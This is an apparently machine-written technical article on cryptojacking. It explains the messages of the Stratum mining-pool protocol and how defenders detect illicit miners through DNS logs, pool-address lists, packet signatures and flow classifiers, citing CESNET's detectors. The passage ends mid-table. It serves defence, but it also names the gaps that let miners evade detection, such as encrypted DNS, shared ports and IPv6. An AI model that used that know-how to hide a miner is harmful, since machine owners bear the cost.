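# Detecting and blocking cryptocurrency miners by their mining-pool traffic, and how an AI agent's traffic differs

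## How a mining pool works and what it puts on the network

Cryptojacking is the use of other people's computers to mine cryptocurrency without their consent. An intruder breaks into a server, laptop or rented cloud machine, installs a mining program and collects the coins, while the owner pays for the electricity and loses computing time. The program (the "miner") is often ordinary software such as XMRig, which many people run legitimately on their own hardware. To earn anything, it has to keep exchanging messages with a server that assigns work and credits the results, usually a mining pool. These messages are small, regular and in a known format, so defenders use them to find infected machines and cut them off. A newer question is what an AI agent running on a hijacked machine must send and receive, and how well the methods for catching miners would work on it. An AI agent is software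 in which a language model repeatedly chooses actions that tools carry out.

### Hashes, shares and the reason for pools

A cryptocurrency such as Bitcoin or Monero records payments in a blockchain, a sequence of blocks. Anyone can compete to add the next block, and the competition relies on a hash function, a calculation that turns any input into a number nobody can predict without doing the calculation. A miner inserts an arbitrary number, called a nonce, into the header of the block it is trying to add, then computes the header's hash. If the hash is below a threshold called the target, the block is valid and the miner collects the reward. Otherwise, the miner changes the nonce and tries again. The more hashes a miner computes per second, known as its hash rate, the more likely it is to find a valid block first.

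A mining pool is a server that hands out mining work to many machines and divides the reward among them. Each unit of work is called a job. *Hardening Stratum, the Bitcoin Pool Mining Protocol* (Recabarren and Carbunar, 2017) describes a solo miner as likely to earn one large reward every several years, while a pool member receives small payments perhaps once a day.

To divide the reward fairly, the operator uses shares to measure how much work each machine did. A share is a hash that meets the pool's target, which is easier than the network's, and so proves that the miner did work. In an example from the technical newsletter Bitcoin Optech, the network accepts only hashes in the lowest 1% of the range, and the pool accepts any in the lowest 10%. About one share in ten is then also a valid block, and each share represents a tenth of the work that a block takes on average. Under the simplest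 payment scheme, the member receives 10% of a block's reward for every share, including any that is also a valid block.

A thief cannot bypass the pool by keeping a winning hash. The pool writes the payment to its own wallet into the block before it sends the job, as reaster.dev's *How pools dispatch work and miners send shares back* explains for Monero, and changing the payee would change the hash. The miner also cannot work offline for a month and submit everything at the end, because each new block on the network makes the open jobs worthless. It has to keep contacting the pool's server, which has an account for the thief, to fetch new jobs and submit shares while they still count. A solo miner works with a blockchain node, according to *CryptoCatch* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), so mining without a pool would still produce traffic, and the thief would lose the steady income.

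Illicit miners favour Monero because it can be mined profitably on the ordinary computers they hijack. Bitcoin mining moved years ago to ASICs, chips that only compute Bitcoin's hash, and an office computer can't compete with them. Since November 2019, Monero has used a hash function called RandomX, which runs small random programs against a 2-gigabyte table in memory. According to reaster.dev, an ordinary processor does this about as efficiently as a custom chip. Monero also conceals who paid whom, which makes criminals harder to trace. *How to Detect Cryptocurrency Miners?* (Veselý and Žádník, 2019) cites an estimate that malware had mined nearly 5% of all Monero in circulation, worth 175 million dollars. *Under the Dark* (Zhang, Hong and colleagues, 2023) reports an internet scan for unadvertised mining pools, in which 3,609 of the 7,629 services found handled Monero.

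Individual hijacked machines mine slowly. The largest campaign that Dahan (2025) reports in *Cryptominers’ Anatomy* for Zephyr, a smaller coin, had more than 1,400 active victims and a combined rate of 800,000 hashes a second, or roughly 570 per victim. The arithmetic below uses rates of that order, from some hundreds to a few thousand hashes a second per machine.

### A Stratum session, message by message

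Stratum is the family of message formats that miners and pools use to exchange work and results. Its mining version appeared in late 2012 to replace an older scheme called getwork. Bitcoin Wiki's *Stratum mining protocol* notes that it never got a formal standard, so each currency has its own dialect, and some have several. In every dialect, the miner opens the connection to the pool, so the connection starts inside the victim's network. It runs over TCP, the internet's ordinary method for reliable delivery, and the two sides exchange short lines of text in JSON, a notation that pairs names with values.

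The table shows shortened messages from three dialects. The Bitcoin samples come from *For mining software developers* (itoonx, 2017), a copy of the session log that Slush Pool, the oldest mining pool, published for programmers. The Monero samples come from *Stratum mining protocol* (Lethean, 2025), a copy of XMRig's notes. In the Ethereum samples, the login follows Zhang and colleagues, and the other messages follow GetBlock's *eth_getWork* and *eth_submitWork*.

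| Step | Bitcoin | Ethereum-style | Monero |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open | `{"method":"mining.subscribe"}` then `{"method":"mining.authorize", "params":["slush.miner1","password"]}` | `{"method":"eth_submitLogin", "params":["0x…wallet…"]}` | `{"method":"login", "params":{"login":"48edfH…","pass":"x"}}` |
| Job | `{"method":"mining.notify", "params":["bf","4d16b6…",…]}` | `{"result":["0xce5e…","0x0000…","0x00a3…","0x42"]}` | `{"method":"job", "params":{"blob":"0707d5…","job_id":"4BiGm3…","target":"b88d0600"}}` |
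| Submit | `{"method":"mining.submit", "params":["slush.miner1","bf","00000001","504e86ed","b2957c02"]}` | `{"method":"eth_submitWork", "params":["0x0…1","0x1234…","0x1234…"]}` | `{"method":"submit", "params":{"id":"1be0b7…","job_id":"4BiGm3…","nonce":"d0030040","result":"e1364b…"}}` |
| Confirm | `{"id":4,"result":true}` | `{"id":1,"result":true}` | `{"result":{"status":"OK"}}` |

A Bitcoin miner starts by sending the pool two requests. The first subscribes the connection to jobs, and the pool's reply contains a string unique to that connection, so that pool members don't duplicate each other's work. The second gives a username and password. Monero's version of the protocol combines these steps in one login request, and the pool's reply contains a session identifier and the first job, so the miner can start hashing immediately. In the Ethereum version, the pool answers the login with only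 "true", and the miner then requests work with `eth_getWork`.

The opening also contains the thief's wallet address, to which the pool will send the money. A Monero miner puts it in the `login` field, and an Ethereum-style miner puts it in the list after `eth_submitLogin`. In the Bitcoin dialect, the miner sends a username in its place. Veselý and Žádník distinguish pools that require an account, where the username is an account name like the `slush.miner1` above, from pools without registration, where the username is the address itself. Either kind of username may have a suffix to tell one machine from another. The password means almost nothing, and most mining software sends the letter x.

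A detail here affects anyone who reads captured traffic. Bitcoin's `mining.submit` repeats the username with every share. Monero's `submit` contains only the session identifier, so the wallet passes once, at login, on a connection that may then stay open for days. Someone who starts recording on the second day will see plenty of shares and no wallet. (If the miner reaches the pool through a proxy, the address may not be on the victim's connection at all.)

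After the opening messages, the pool sends the miner a job. A Monero job consists mainly of the "blob" (about 76 bytes of block header, written as 152 hexadecimal characters), along with a job identifier and the target. The miner changes only the blob's four-byte nonce. Bitcoin's `mining.notify` has nine fields, including the hash of the previous block and the pieces from which the miner assembles the transaction that pays the pool. The Ethereum-style reply is a plain list whose third item is the target.

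The miner then computes hashes and submits nothing until it finds a share. The submission identifies the job and includes the nonce that produced the share, so the pool can recompute the hash and check it. The pool replies "true" or "OK" if the share is valid, and otherwise returns an error such as "Low difficulty share". In the Bitcoin dialect, a share for a stale job gets error code 21, "Job not found".

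A pool can send a miner a new job before the miner has submitted a share for the last one. When anyone finds a block, inside or outside the pool, the pool sends new work to all its miners at once, typically within half a second according to reaster.dev, and they abandon their current job. Some pools also send a new job when transactions with higher fees arrive. A Monero miner that has had nothing to send for about a minute sends a small `keepalived` message, and the pool replies `KEEPALIVED`. This keeps the pool from closing the connection, which it would otherwise do after about 15 minutes without traffic. The Monero dialect of the protocol consists of four requests and one notification that the pool pushes to miners.

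Ethereum's pool protocols vary more. According to 2Miners' *What is Network Protocol?*, the first Ethereum pools passed on the commands of the blockchain's own node software, which is why that form is called EthProxy. Next came a protocol closer to Bitcoin's Stratum, then a version from NiceHash, a marketplace for hash rate, and then variants from makers of mining hardware. Ethereum no longer uses mining, but as Shi and colleagues point out, offshoots such as Ethereum Classic still do, and miners there still send these messages.

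### Stratum V2

Everything above describes version 1 of Stratum, which sends its text unencrypted unless the operator adds TLS, the standard encryption for internet connections. Stratum V2 uses a compact binary format instead of text and has encryption built in. According to *Noise-SV2*, the documentation of Stratum V2's encryption library, the two ends first agree on a secret key through a handshake from the Noise protocol. They then encrypt everything with one of two standard ciphers, and signatures let them check each message's origin. V2 also lacks the opening `mining.subscribe` message. Searching packets for the words in the table would therefore find nothing in a V2 session.

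This kind of encryption does little to hide the length of messages. The Noise Protocol specification defines a transport message as the encrypted content plus 16 bytes of authentication data, so an observer can subtract 16 bytes from the message's size to get the size of the content. The new format might even increase traffic, because Stratum V2's *Discussion*, part of the official specification, suggests using the saved bandwidth for more frequent submissions, which would allow each machine's hash rate to be measured more precisely.

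It is unclear how soon V2 will matter for hijacked machines. Zhang and colleagues left it out of their scans in 2022 because few used it, and Shi and colleagues still found only a few pools on it in their 2026 paper. In May 2026 AntPool, F2Pool, Foundry and other companies joined the V2 working group, and ForkLog put the newcomers' combined share at 75% or more of Bitcoin's hash rate. But joining the group doesn't mean a pool is about to switch off version 1, and translation proxies let old machines work with V2 pools. More importantly, the push for V2 comes from Bitcoin, while the typical cryptojacker mines Monero, where encrypted pool traffic is version 1 inside TLS.

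### The rhythm of shares

How often a miner submits a share follows from two numbers:

expected seconds between shares = share difficulty / hash rate

In Monero, the share difficulty is the average number of hashes it takes to find one share. At difficulty 30,000, a machine computing 1,000 hashes a second finds a share about every 30 seconds. The difficulty can also be read from an unencrypted job. The target `b88d0600` in the table, with its bytes in reverse order, is the number 429,496. The part of the hash compared with the target has 2³² (about 4.3 billion) possible values, so one hash in 10,000 falls below it, which means the difficulty is 10,000. The same machine would find a share about every 10 seconds on that job.

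Bitcoin measures difficulty in larger units. A difficulty of 1 requires a hash with 32 leading zero bits, which takes about 2³² attempts, so the formula for Bitcoin is difficulty × 2³² / hash rate. A specialised machine making 100 trillion hashes a second needs a difficulty near 700,000 to keep to the same 30 seconds.

The formula gives the average time between shares, but individual gaps vary widely. Each hash is an independent draw, so the gaps follow an exponential distribution. With a mean of 30 seconds, about 37% of gaps are longer than the mean and 5% are longer than 90 seconds. The machine's daily total is much steadier, averaging about 2,880 shares with a standard deviation of 54.

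If the difficulty were the same for every miner, faster machines would submit shares more often. A 64-core workstation at 50,000 hashes a second is 250 times as fast as a Raspberry Pi at 200, so either the workstation would flood the pool with submissions or the Pi would hardly ever find a share. Pools therefore adjust the difficulty separately for each connection. According to reaster.dev, the pool compares the recent interval between a miner's shares with a target, typically one share per 30 seconds, and raises the difficulty if shares come too fast or lowers it if they come too slowly. A limit on the size of each step and a tolerance band keep the difficulty from fluctuating too much. It settles near 6,000 for the Pi and 1.5 million for the workstation, and an outside observer then sees both submit shares at about the same rate.

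Monero pools send the new difficulty as part of the next job, while Bitcoin pools send it in a separate message, `mining.set_difficulty`. Recabarren and Carbunar recorded traffic between one Bitcoin machine and F2Pool over 13 days. On the day they charted, most of these adjustments came shortly after the session started. The first minutes of a connection can therefore look different from the hours that follow.

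Anyone who knows the difficulty and the interval between shares can calculate a miner's hash rate, and from that the miner's income. Recabarren and Carbunar predicted miners' earnings from packet timestamps alone, and concluded that encrypting Stratum would not protect its users' privacy. They were concerned about miners whom robbers or the police might target. Several detectors use the same leak to find unauthorized miners.

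### How little traffic it is

Shi and colleagues recorded 65,152 packets in 1,597 minutes of Monero mining at C3pool, a public pool. That is about 41 packets a minute, or 58,700 a day. The dataset summary gives no total in bytes, but assuming an average of 140 bytes per packet, a day's traffic comes to about 8 megabytes. A high-definition video stream at 5 megabits a second uses that much in 13 seconds.

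This is probably too high for a single infected machine. The team ran several virtual machines in parallel and does not say how many produced the Monero figure. A machine that finds two shares a minute should produce about eight packets from them, counting the submission, the pool's answer and the TCP acknowledgements, plus a few more for new jobs and keepalives. So 41 packets a minute suggests several miners or an unusually low difficulty. A second recording in the same dataset, of a miner posing as malware, has 22,111 packets in 984 minutes, or 22 a minute, which is about 4.5 megabytes a day at the same assumed packet size. The assumed 140 bytes may also be too high, since Veselý and Žádník found that mining packets mostly measure between 40 and 120 bytes. Even at the higher estimate, an alarm on unusual data volume will not catch a miner. The traffic stands out mainly because it lasts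 so long, often many hours with one server.

### Where a defender can look

Before the first Stratum message, the infected machine usually has to look up the pool's address. People configure miners with a name, such as `eth-us2.dwarfpool.com`, which the Domain Name System (DNS) translates into the numerical address needed to connect. The server that answers these lookups, the DNS resolver, often belongs to the organisation, and its log can show which machine requested which name and when. Others along the path can also read an ordinary lookup because the original design of DNS had no security features, according to an IETF draft on encrypting it. However, a lookup doesn't prove that the machine connected to the pool, and a miner configured with the numerical address makes no lookup.

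Once the connection exists, routers and firewalls can keep a flow record of it, which lists the addresses, ports, times, and packet and byte counts but none of the content. Networks keep flow records because recording all the traffic would take so much storage. On the Czech academic network that Veselý and Žádník studied, six hours of traffic came to 27.8 billion packets and 99.5 terabytes. The equipment closes a record after a set time and starts another, so a day of mining may appear as several records. Large providers reduce the data further by sampling. The provider that supplied Zhang and colleagues with data kept one packet in a thousand, and at that rate about 59 of the 58,700 daily packets in the C3pool recording would remain. That is enough to show contact with a suspicious address but too few to measure a 30-second rhythm.

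The port in a flow record is the number that directs a connection to a particular service on the server. Ports help identify many services, but they are a poor clue to mining because Stratum has no assigned port. Zhang and colleagues found unadvertised pools on 425 ports. The most used were 443 and 80, the standard ports for encrypted and plain web traffic, which firewalls nearly always allow. Together, these two ports accounted for about a third of the activity.

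It also matters which side of the router the traffic is recorded on, because most offices and homes use address translation, which lets many machines share one public address. A record made inside the network identifies the individual machine, while one made outside, such as at the internet provider, shows only the shared address and not which of perhaps hundreds of computers behind it is mining.

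With a full packet capture of an unencrypted Stratum version 1 session, the defender can read the method names, the jobs, the shares and, if the capture includes the login, the wallet address. TLS hides this text, but the defender can still see the IP addresses, the ports, and the size and time of each packet. The server's name is usually also visible at the start of a TLS connection.

The pool's own records are the most complete, covering every member's shares, addresses and payments. Defenders seldom have access to them, but some public pools show a wallet's totals to anyone who enters its address. Dahan used such pages to investigate several thieves. One wallet's dashboard showed 5.6 million hashes a second, which implied thousands of compromised machines. That campaign had been running since at least 2018 and had earned at least 1,702 Monero coins, about 280,000 dollars. In another campaign,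 which mined Zephyr, the total hash rate rose and fell every 24 hours. Dahan took this as a sign that the victims were personal computers whose owners switched them off at night, and used the low point to work out which time zone most of the owners lived in.

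## Matching DNS lookups, addresses and messages to known pools

Public mining pools publish their addresses so that miners can connect, which means defenders can collect them too. The simplest ways to find a miner are to compare network traffic with a list of these addresses or with the fixed words of the Stratum protocol. A defender would usually start with DNS logs, then check the addresses in flow records, and search inside packets last because that takes the most equipment.

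### Lookups of pool names

This check needs the DNS resolver's log, preferably with the answers as well as the requests. The rule compares each requested name with a list of known pool names. In Suricata, a free program that searches network traffic for patterns, the core of such a rule could be `dns.query; content:".supportxmr.com"; endswith;`. It raises an alert whenever a machine looks up a name with that ending, which belongs to a large public Monero pool.

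The defender has to decide how much of the domain name to match. *Mining for Better Threat Intelligence*, by the security company ReliaQuest, lists eight pools whose websites and mining servers all have different names. For example, miners connect to `pool.supportxmr.com`, but the pool's website is `supportxmr.com`. A rule that matches the full server name ignores people who are only browsing the website, but it misses any server the pool adds later. The `endswith` rule catches new servers under the pool's domain, but it also raises an alert when someone visits `www.supportxmr.com`. A defender can use both rules, raising an alarm for the full server name and, for any other name under the pool's domain, checking whether a long connection followed.

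A DNS hit proves only that something on the machine looked up the pool's address. That could be a miner, a curious employee or the defender's own script for refreshing the pool list. The absence of a hit proves even less, because the malware may contain the pool's IP address or may have made its only lookup before the log began. A thief can also register a harmless-looking name and point it at the pool's address. Veselý and Žádník suggest checking the addresses in DNS answers as well as the names in requests, which would detect such a name if the list contains the pool's address.

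How useful a DNS log is also depends on where it is recorded. In the bachelor's thesis *Crypto-currency miner detection from extended IP flow data*, Plný (2022) designed a detector for CESNET, which runs the Czech academic network, and left out DNS lookups for two reasons. First, an organisation's machines usually send their lookups to a local resolver, which then asks other servers, so a sensor further out records the resolver's address instead of the infected machine's. Second, machines can encrypt lookups, using DNS over TLS or DNS over HTTPS, and send them to an outside resolver. These lookups don't appear in the organisation's own log, and those sent over HTTPS resemble ordinary web traffic.

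### An Amazon alert for pool lookups

Cloud providers sell the same check as a service. Amazon's is part of GuardDuty, which watches customers' rented machines for signs of intrusion. One of its alerts is called `CryptoCurrency:EC2/BitcoinTool.B!DNS`, and AWS's *GuardDuty finding format* explains such names. "CryptoCurrency" is the purpose of the suspected activity, "EC2" is Amazon's name for a rented virtual machine, "BitcoinTool" is the threat family, and "B" is the variant. "DNS" means the evidence was a lookup of a known cryptocurrency-related name.

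According to AWS's *GuardDuty EC2 finding types*, the alert applies to any domain connected with Bitcoin or other cryptocurrency activity, not just mining, and has high severity by default. A company that runs a wallet or a blockchain node on the machine should therefore expect it. AWS advises such customers to suppress the alert with a rule that matches both the alert type and the machine's identifier. A rule that matched only the type would also hide the alert for any hijacked machine in the account.

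GuardDuty can read DNS lookups only when the machine uses Amazon's resolvers, which is the default, according to AWS's *GuardDuty foundational data sources*. If malware sends its lookups to Google's public resolver instead, GuardDuty cannot raise this alert. On Google Cloud, the customer has to turn on DNS logging before a lookup of a pool's name can raise an alert, according to Google Cloud's *Cryptomining detection best practices*.

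Amazon partly closed its gap in April 2023. AWS's *Amazon GuardDuty Adds Three New Threat Detections* (2023) announced alerts for unusual public resolvers, unusual DNS over HTTPS and unusual DNS over TLS. The alerts use flow records and fire when a machine contacts a public resolver it has not recently used. They cannot show which name the machine looked up, and their severity is only medium. If legitimate software on the machine already uses the same encrypted resolver, a miner's lookups would presumably raise no alert.

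Fixed lists also miss new domains. AWS's *Amazon GuardDuty introduces machine learning domain reputation model* describes a model that scores unfamiliar domains by their popularity, their history and their links to known malicious or cryptocurrency-related domains and addresses. GuardDuty raises a separate high-severity alert when a domain scores low and appears connected to cryptocurrency. This can flag a pool before anyone adds it to a list, but a low score is weaker evidence than a match with a domain the pool has published.

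### Destination addresses and ports

Malware that skips the DNS lookup still has to connect to a pool, so a defender can compare the destination address and port in each flow record with a denylist, a list of names or addresses to which connections are refused. A match can also raise an alert without blocking the connection. Datadog's *Connection to cryptomining pool* describes a rule of this kind, which adds outside information about each destination to the flow data and alerts when the destination's category is "mining pool". Many pools use a separate port for each currency, so the port can also indicate which coin the machine is mining.

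Google Cloud publishes an example of its alert for listed addresses, and the example shows how little evidence such an alert needs. In Google Cloud's *Malware*, the alert consists of the following main fields:

| Field in the alert | Value in the example | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| `category` | `Malware: Cryptomining Bad IP` | The type of alert |
| `indicator`, `ruleName` | `ip`, `bad_ip` | An address matched the list |
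| `instanceDetails` | Project, zone and machine | Which rented machine to investigate |
| `srcIp`, `destIp` | Two addresses | The two ends of the connection |
| `protocol` | `1.0` | The standard number of the protocol used |
| `indicatorContext` | Country, network operator and similar | Who runs the listed address |
| `severity` | `LOW` | Google's ranking |

In the example, the log entry is timestamped 17:40:05 and the alert comes 32 seconds later, so the check is fast. However, the entry has no ports, and its protocol number is 1, which is ICMP, the protocol for the "ping" messages that test whether a server is reachable. Stratum runs over TCP, which is number 6. The example may just contain a placeholder, but read literally it describes a ping to a listed address, which can't be used for mining.

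Google ranks this alert as low severity. Yet Google Cloud's *Security Command Center Cryptomining Protection Program* lists the same alert among the "positive indications" of a mining attack, and Amazon ranks its equivalent as high severity. All three assessments are based on a match between one address and a list. To investigate further, Google tells customers to search the flow logs for every record with the listed address. Those records show how long the connection lasted and how much data it carried, which help distinguish hours of small messages from a few seconds of loading a web page.

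### Shared ports and shared addresses

Port numbers are a less reliable sign of mining than they used to be. According to ReliaQuest, most pools once used distinctive ports such as 3333 and 7777, but newer pools use other ports to avoid detection. AWS's advice to customers still lists port 3333 as a sign of mining. Plný found that five of the ten largest Monero pools offered port 3333, but five offered port 443 and three offered port 80. A rule for either of those two ports would also match ordinary web browsing.

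Four of the ten largest Bitcoin pools in Plný's list accepted miners on port 25, the port for delivering email. Veselý and Žádník say pools do this to get through firewalls. A miner using port 25 could trigger a misleading spam alert in GuardDuty, which raises a medium-severity alert when a machine with no history of using that port contacts another server on it. GuardDuty has a similar alert for any unfamiliar remote port, which might detect a miner on port 3333 without a list of known pools.

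Matching the port as well as the address removes many of these mistakes, but not all. A pool can run its website and its mining service on the same address and port. Hosting companies also put many unrelated websites behind one address, and flow records don't include the site names that would distinguish them. A person reading one of those sites then appears to have contacted a pool. Akamai, which collected addresses by mapping the computers that form the Monero network, warns of similar false positives where a server also does other work, and of computers that the mapping missed.

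When a pool runs on a rented cloud server, the provider may later give its address to another customer, and connections to that address then have nothing to do with mining. GuardDuty's alerts from flow records also do not cover IPv6, the newer addressing system, so a miner on Amazon's cloud that reaches its pool over IPv6 escapes the address check even if the pool is on the list.

### Building a pool list and keeping it current

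ReliaQuest builds its list in four steps. A script first downloads the names of active pools from websites that publish mining statistics. It then visits each pool's site and extracts the server names from the instructions for new miners. If the site gives no server names, programs such as Sublist3r search public sources for names under the pool's domain, and the company keeps those that contain a currency's abbreviation or another mining word. Finally, the script looks up the names to get their current addresses.

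Veselý and Žádník built a public catalogue, sMaSheD, with more manual work. Administrators copied the configurations that large pools published, and the software then looked up the server names and tested the addresses. In August 2018 the catalogue had 58 pools with 212 servers and 987 addresses. Each server name had between four and five addresses on average, partly because pools spread their miners over many machines. Some pools also give miners different addresses by location, so lookups from Prague may not return the addresses that a victim in Singapore would use. A list of names is shorter and goes out of date more slowly than a list of addresses.

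To keep addresses current, the catalogue repeats the lookups and sends each server a mining message to check whether it responds like a pool. A full round took about 60 minutes for 3,954 combinations of address, port and protocol. Veselý and Žádník compared their tester with cgminer, an established mining program, on 1,983 addresses and ports, and both tools identified the same mining servers. They also tried to guess new server names by combining currency abbreviations, country codes and pool domains, but this produced far too many nonexistent names, and checking them took too long. ReliaQuest's search of public sources avoids most of that guessing.

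The catalogue keeps the result of every test, including failures, which helps when investigating older traffic. An address that belongs to a pool today may have belonged to someone else in March, so the defender should compare March's flow records with the list as it stood in March.

Plný's script rebuilt its list of pool addresses and ports once a day. It started from published lists of pools, including the ten largest for each of Bitcoin, Ethereum and Monero, looked up their IPv4 and IPv6 addresses, and paired each address with the pool's ports. It kept only the pairs where the server answered a Stratum request. Testing every known mining port on every server would have found ports the pools did not advertise, but Plný decided against it because it would take long and operators of other networks might mistake the script for an attacker scanning for weaknesses.

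Even an up-to-date list has gaps. Three of the ten largest Bitcoin pools on Plný's list published no ports. Veselý and Žádník give the example of Bitfury, which then had about 3% of Bitcoin's hash rate and no public page with connection instructions. These lists start from statistics websites, which never include the unadvertised pools that criminals set up.

### Searching packets for Stratum's words

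A payload check searches packets for text that only a miner or a pool would normally send. If the session is unencrypted, it can detect mining through a new or private server as well as a known pool. Le Jamtel (2018), in a conference talk on mining malware, pointed out that Stratum's readable text makes it easy to write detection rules and extract wallet addresses.

Snort and Suricata use nearly the same format for their rules. An analyst at the SANS Internet Storm Center published a short one for a mining infection whose messages to its server mostly began with the same six bytes. The analyst had ChatGPT draft the rule from a two-sentence description. Its parts are as follows:

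| Part of the rule | Meaning |
|---|---|
| `alert tcp` | Raise an alert and examine TCP traffic |
| `$HOME_NET any -> $EXTERNAL_NET any` | Only traffic from the defender's network to the internet, on any port |
| `content:"\|0C 18 00 00 00 3C\|"` | Find these six bytes, written in hexadecimal |
| `offset:0; depth:6` | Look only at the first six bytes of the content |
| `flow:to_server,established` | Only messages to the server on a working connection |
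| `sid:1000001; rev:1` | The rule's number and version |

To find a Bitcoin miner, a defender could replace the six bytes with `content:"mining.subscribe"`. They would also have to remove the `offset` and `depth` settings, because the method name does not always start at the same position in the message. Keeping the direction setting would prevent the rule from firing when someone downloads a description of Stratum from an unencrypted website.

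Monero's login message has no distinctive word such as `mining.subscribe`, so a rule has to combine several ordinary words. Snort's *PUA-OTHER Cryptocurrency Miner outbound connection attempt* describes an official rule that looks for a user ID, a password and an "agent" (the name of the mining program). JSON allows both `"method":"login"` and `"method": "login"`, so a search for one exact string will miss the other. Plný's patterns match both by allowing an optional space.

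Plný wrote separate patterns for requests and replies. A request matched if it contained any of several strings, such as `"method":`, `"params":` or the beginning of `mining.set_difficulty`. Replies have fewer distinctive words, and searching for `"id":` produced many false alarms, so Plný required `id`, `result` and `error` together.

Rules that look for keywords in mining messages can also match traffic from Electrum, a Bitcoin wallet that does no mining. An older Electrum specification says that both the wallet and miners use the Stratum protocol, and their messages have the same fields for an identifier, a method and parameters. The method names differ. Electrum's current documentation lists names such as `blockchain.headers.subscribe`, while a Bitcoin miner sends `mining.subscribe`. A rule for "subscribe" alone would match both, and so would Plný's patterns for `"method":` and `"params":`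 if the wallet's connection were unencrypted.

A match on a specific message pattern is much stronger evidence than a match on a name or an address, because it shows that the machine sent a pool login or a share. If the capture also contains the server's jobs and its "OK" replies to shares, it proves that the machine is mining. The traffic cannot show whether the machine's owner agreed to this. Snort puts its rule in the category of potentially unwanted applications, partly because people sometimes install such software themselves.

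The drawback is the processing needed to search all that content. CESNET's sensors reduce this work by adding only a little content to each flow record. According to *CESNET-MINER22*, the Czech Technical University in Prague's paper on the published dataset, they keep the first 100 bytes in each direction and work on lines carrying 100 gigabits a second. That is enough content to recognise a Monero login but not to identify the thief. In XMRig's usual format, about 60 characters precede the wallet address, so only about the first 40 of its 95 characters fit into the record.

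### Names in an encrypted connection

TLS prevents defenders from searching the payload, but some of the handshake, the opening exchange in which the two ends agree on keys, is readable. The client's first message usually includes the name of the server it is trying to reach, in a field called Server Name Indication. The server uses this field to select the right website when several share one address. A defender can read the name there even when the machine encrypted its DNS lookup.

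The client sets the name, so it may not identify the pool. Mining software can leave the field empty, particularly when it is configured with an IP address, or send the name of a harmless website if the pool's server ignores the field. The name also appears only once per connection, so only the first flow record of a long connection contains it, as Plný notes.

Plný searched these names for two groups of words instead of comparing them with a list. The first group was the abbreviations btc, eth, xmr and rvn (for Ravencoin), with a dot or hyphen on at least one side. The second was "pool", "mine" and "mining". A name scored 1 if it matched both groups, 0.5 if it matched one, and 0 if it matched neither. The server name `xmr-eu1.nanopool.org` scores 1. The pool `ethermine.org` scores only 0.5, because "eth" has no dot or hyphen next to it. Names unrelated to mining can also score 0.5. For example,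 `minecraft.net` contains "mine", and `www.ethz.ch`, the website of a Swiss university, contains ".eth".

In TLS 1.2 and earlier, an observer can also read the server's certificate, the signed file that the server uses to prove its identity. It lists the names and dates for which it is valid and the organisation that issued it. A pool's name there can expose a miner that left the server name empty. A self-signed certificate, which the server's operator issues without an outside authority, is weaker evidence because many private services use one too.

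TLS 1.3 encrypts the certificate, so a passive observer can no longer read it. The server name the client requests is still readable in an ordinary TLS 1.3 connection. The Encrypted Client Hello extension can hide that name too, leaving the observer only the name of the company whose servers receive the connection. A defender could still get the certificate by connecting to the suspected server, which is a form of active probing.

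### Two detectors on the Czech academic network

Both Czech projects combined lists with other evidence and tested the combination on real traffic. Veselý and Žádník used ordinary flow records without packet content. Their system grouped the records by source address, destination address and destination port, and every 60 seconds a classifier checked whether each group resembled mining. If a group did, the system looked up the server in its list and, if it wasn't there, sent it a mining request.

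They tried two classifiers. The manual one gave each group a point for every condition it met, such as an average packet size of 35 to 80 or 105 to 110 bytes, a duration over 300 seconds, and few records of connections opening or closing. The other was a decision tree, which software learned from examples as a series of yes-or-no questions about the same measurements. The training data covered 15 minutes in February 2018 at three large organisations with more than 50,000 users. It contained 273 groups of mining traffic and 356,574 groups of other traffic.

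| Classifier | Mining traffic flagged | Other traffic flagged | Expected false alarms in the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual conditions | 89.7% | 8.6% | about 30,700 |
| Decision tree | 95.3% | 2.6% | about 9,300 |

The last column comes from multiplying the false-positive rate by the 356,574 harmless groups. The decision tree would find about 260 of the 273 mining groups but also raise 9,300 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 37 would be real. The server list and the probe are therefore necessary. With them, Veselý and Žádník report 100% detection and no false alarms, but they acknowledge that the same system had labelled the test data. A miner that the whole system missed would count as harmless traffic, so the 100% figure is weak evidence of how many miners it would miss elsewhere.

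Plný's system also used the first 100 bytes of content and the server names, checking the most reliable evidence first. If the content contained Stratum, the system flagged the flow immediately. Otherwise, a classifier estimated the probability of mining from figures such as packet counts and duration, and the system combined that probability with the server name's score, if there was one. If there was no server name, the probability had to reach 0.997 for the system to flag the flow.

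The test data consisted of 2,024,903 flow records from December 2021 to February 2022. Of these, 693,237 were mining records, which Plný had identified mainly with the daily pool list, so the test concerns public pools. The system found 621,201 of them, or 89.6%, and flagged 1,323 harmless records, or 0.1%. Most of the success came from the simplest method:

| Evidence behind the decision | Mining records found | Mining records missed | False alarms |
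|---|---|---|---|
| Stratum text | 567,138 | – | 0 |
| Server name and classifier | 937 | 1,165 | 1,243 |
| Classifier alone | 53,126 | 70,871 | 80 |

Matching Stratum text alone caught 82% of all mining records. It caused no false alarms, possibly because similar messages from other programs usually travel inside web requests, whose headers would fill the first 100 bytes. However, Plný had adjusted the patterns on this same data. The classifier's results are also somewhat inflated, because the test included the two weeks of traffic on which Plný had trained it.

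Server names did badly, and the way Plný combined the evidence explains much of it. If *p* is the classifier's probability and *s* is the name score, the method amounts to:

combined probability = *ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*))

A name score of 1 makes the combined result 1 for any *p* above zero, and a score of 0 makes it 0 for any *p* below 1. A pool whose ordinary-looking name scores 0 therefore goes undetected even if the classifier is nearly certain. With a score of 0.5, the result equals *p*. The system flagged combined results above 0.4419 but required 0.997 for flows without a name. A harmless connection to a site with "pool" in its name could therefore cause an alarm even if its traffic looked much less suspicious than that of a flagged flow without a name.

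Plný reduced the false alarms from 1,323 to 137 by ignoring records with seven or fewer packets in either direction. This also excluded 109,738 mining records, and the system then found 519,837 of the original 693,237, or 75%. The loss matters less than it seems for long connections, because one miner produces many records and the defender needs to catch only some of them.

CESNET began running the detector on its network on 1 April 2022. In about a month it produced almost 100,000 alerts, and Plný knew of one false alarm. Most alerts came from Stratum text, and about 300 came from server names combined with the classifier. The number of infected or misused machines could be far smaller than the number of alerts, because the system sent a new alert for every five records of a connection. If the network closed a record every five minutes, a single miner running all month would cause about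 1,700 alerts, and about 60 such miners would account for the total. Plný does not say how many alerts anyone checked, and expects that many miners went undetected.

The table compares the checks by what they cost and how they fail.

| Check | Data and cost | What defeats it | Typical false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNS lookup against pool names | Resolver log and a name list; very cheap | A numerical address in the malware, an unlisted name, an outside or encrypted resolver | A person opening the pool's website |
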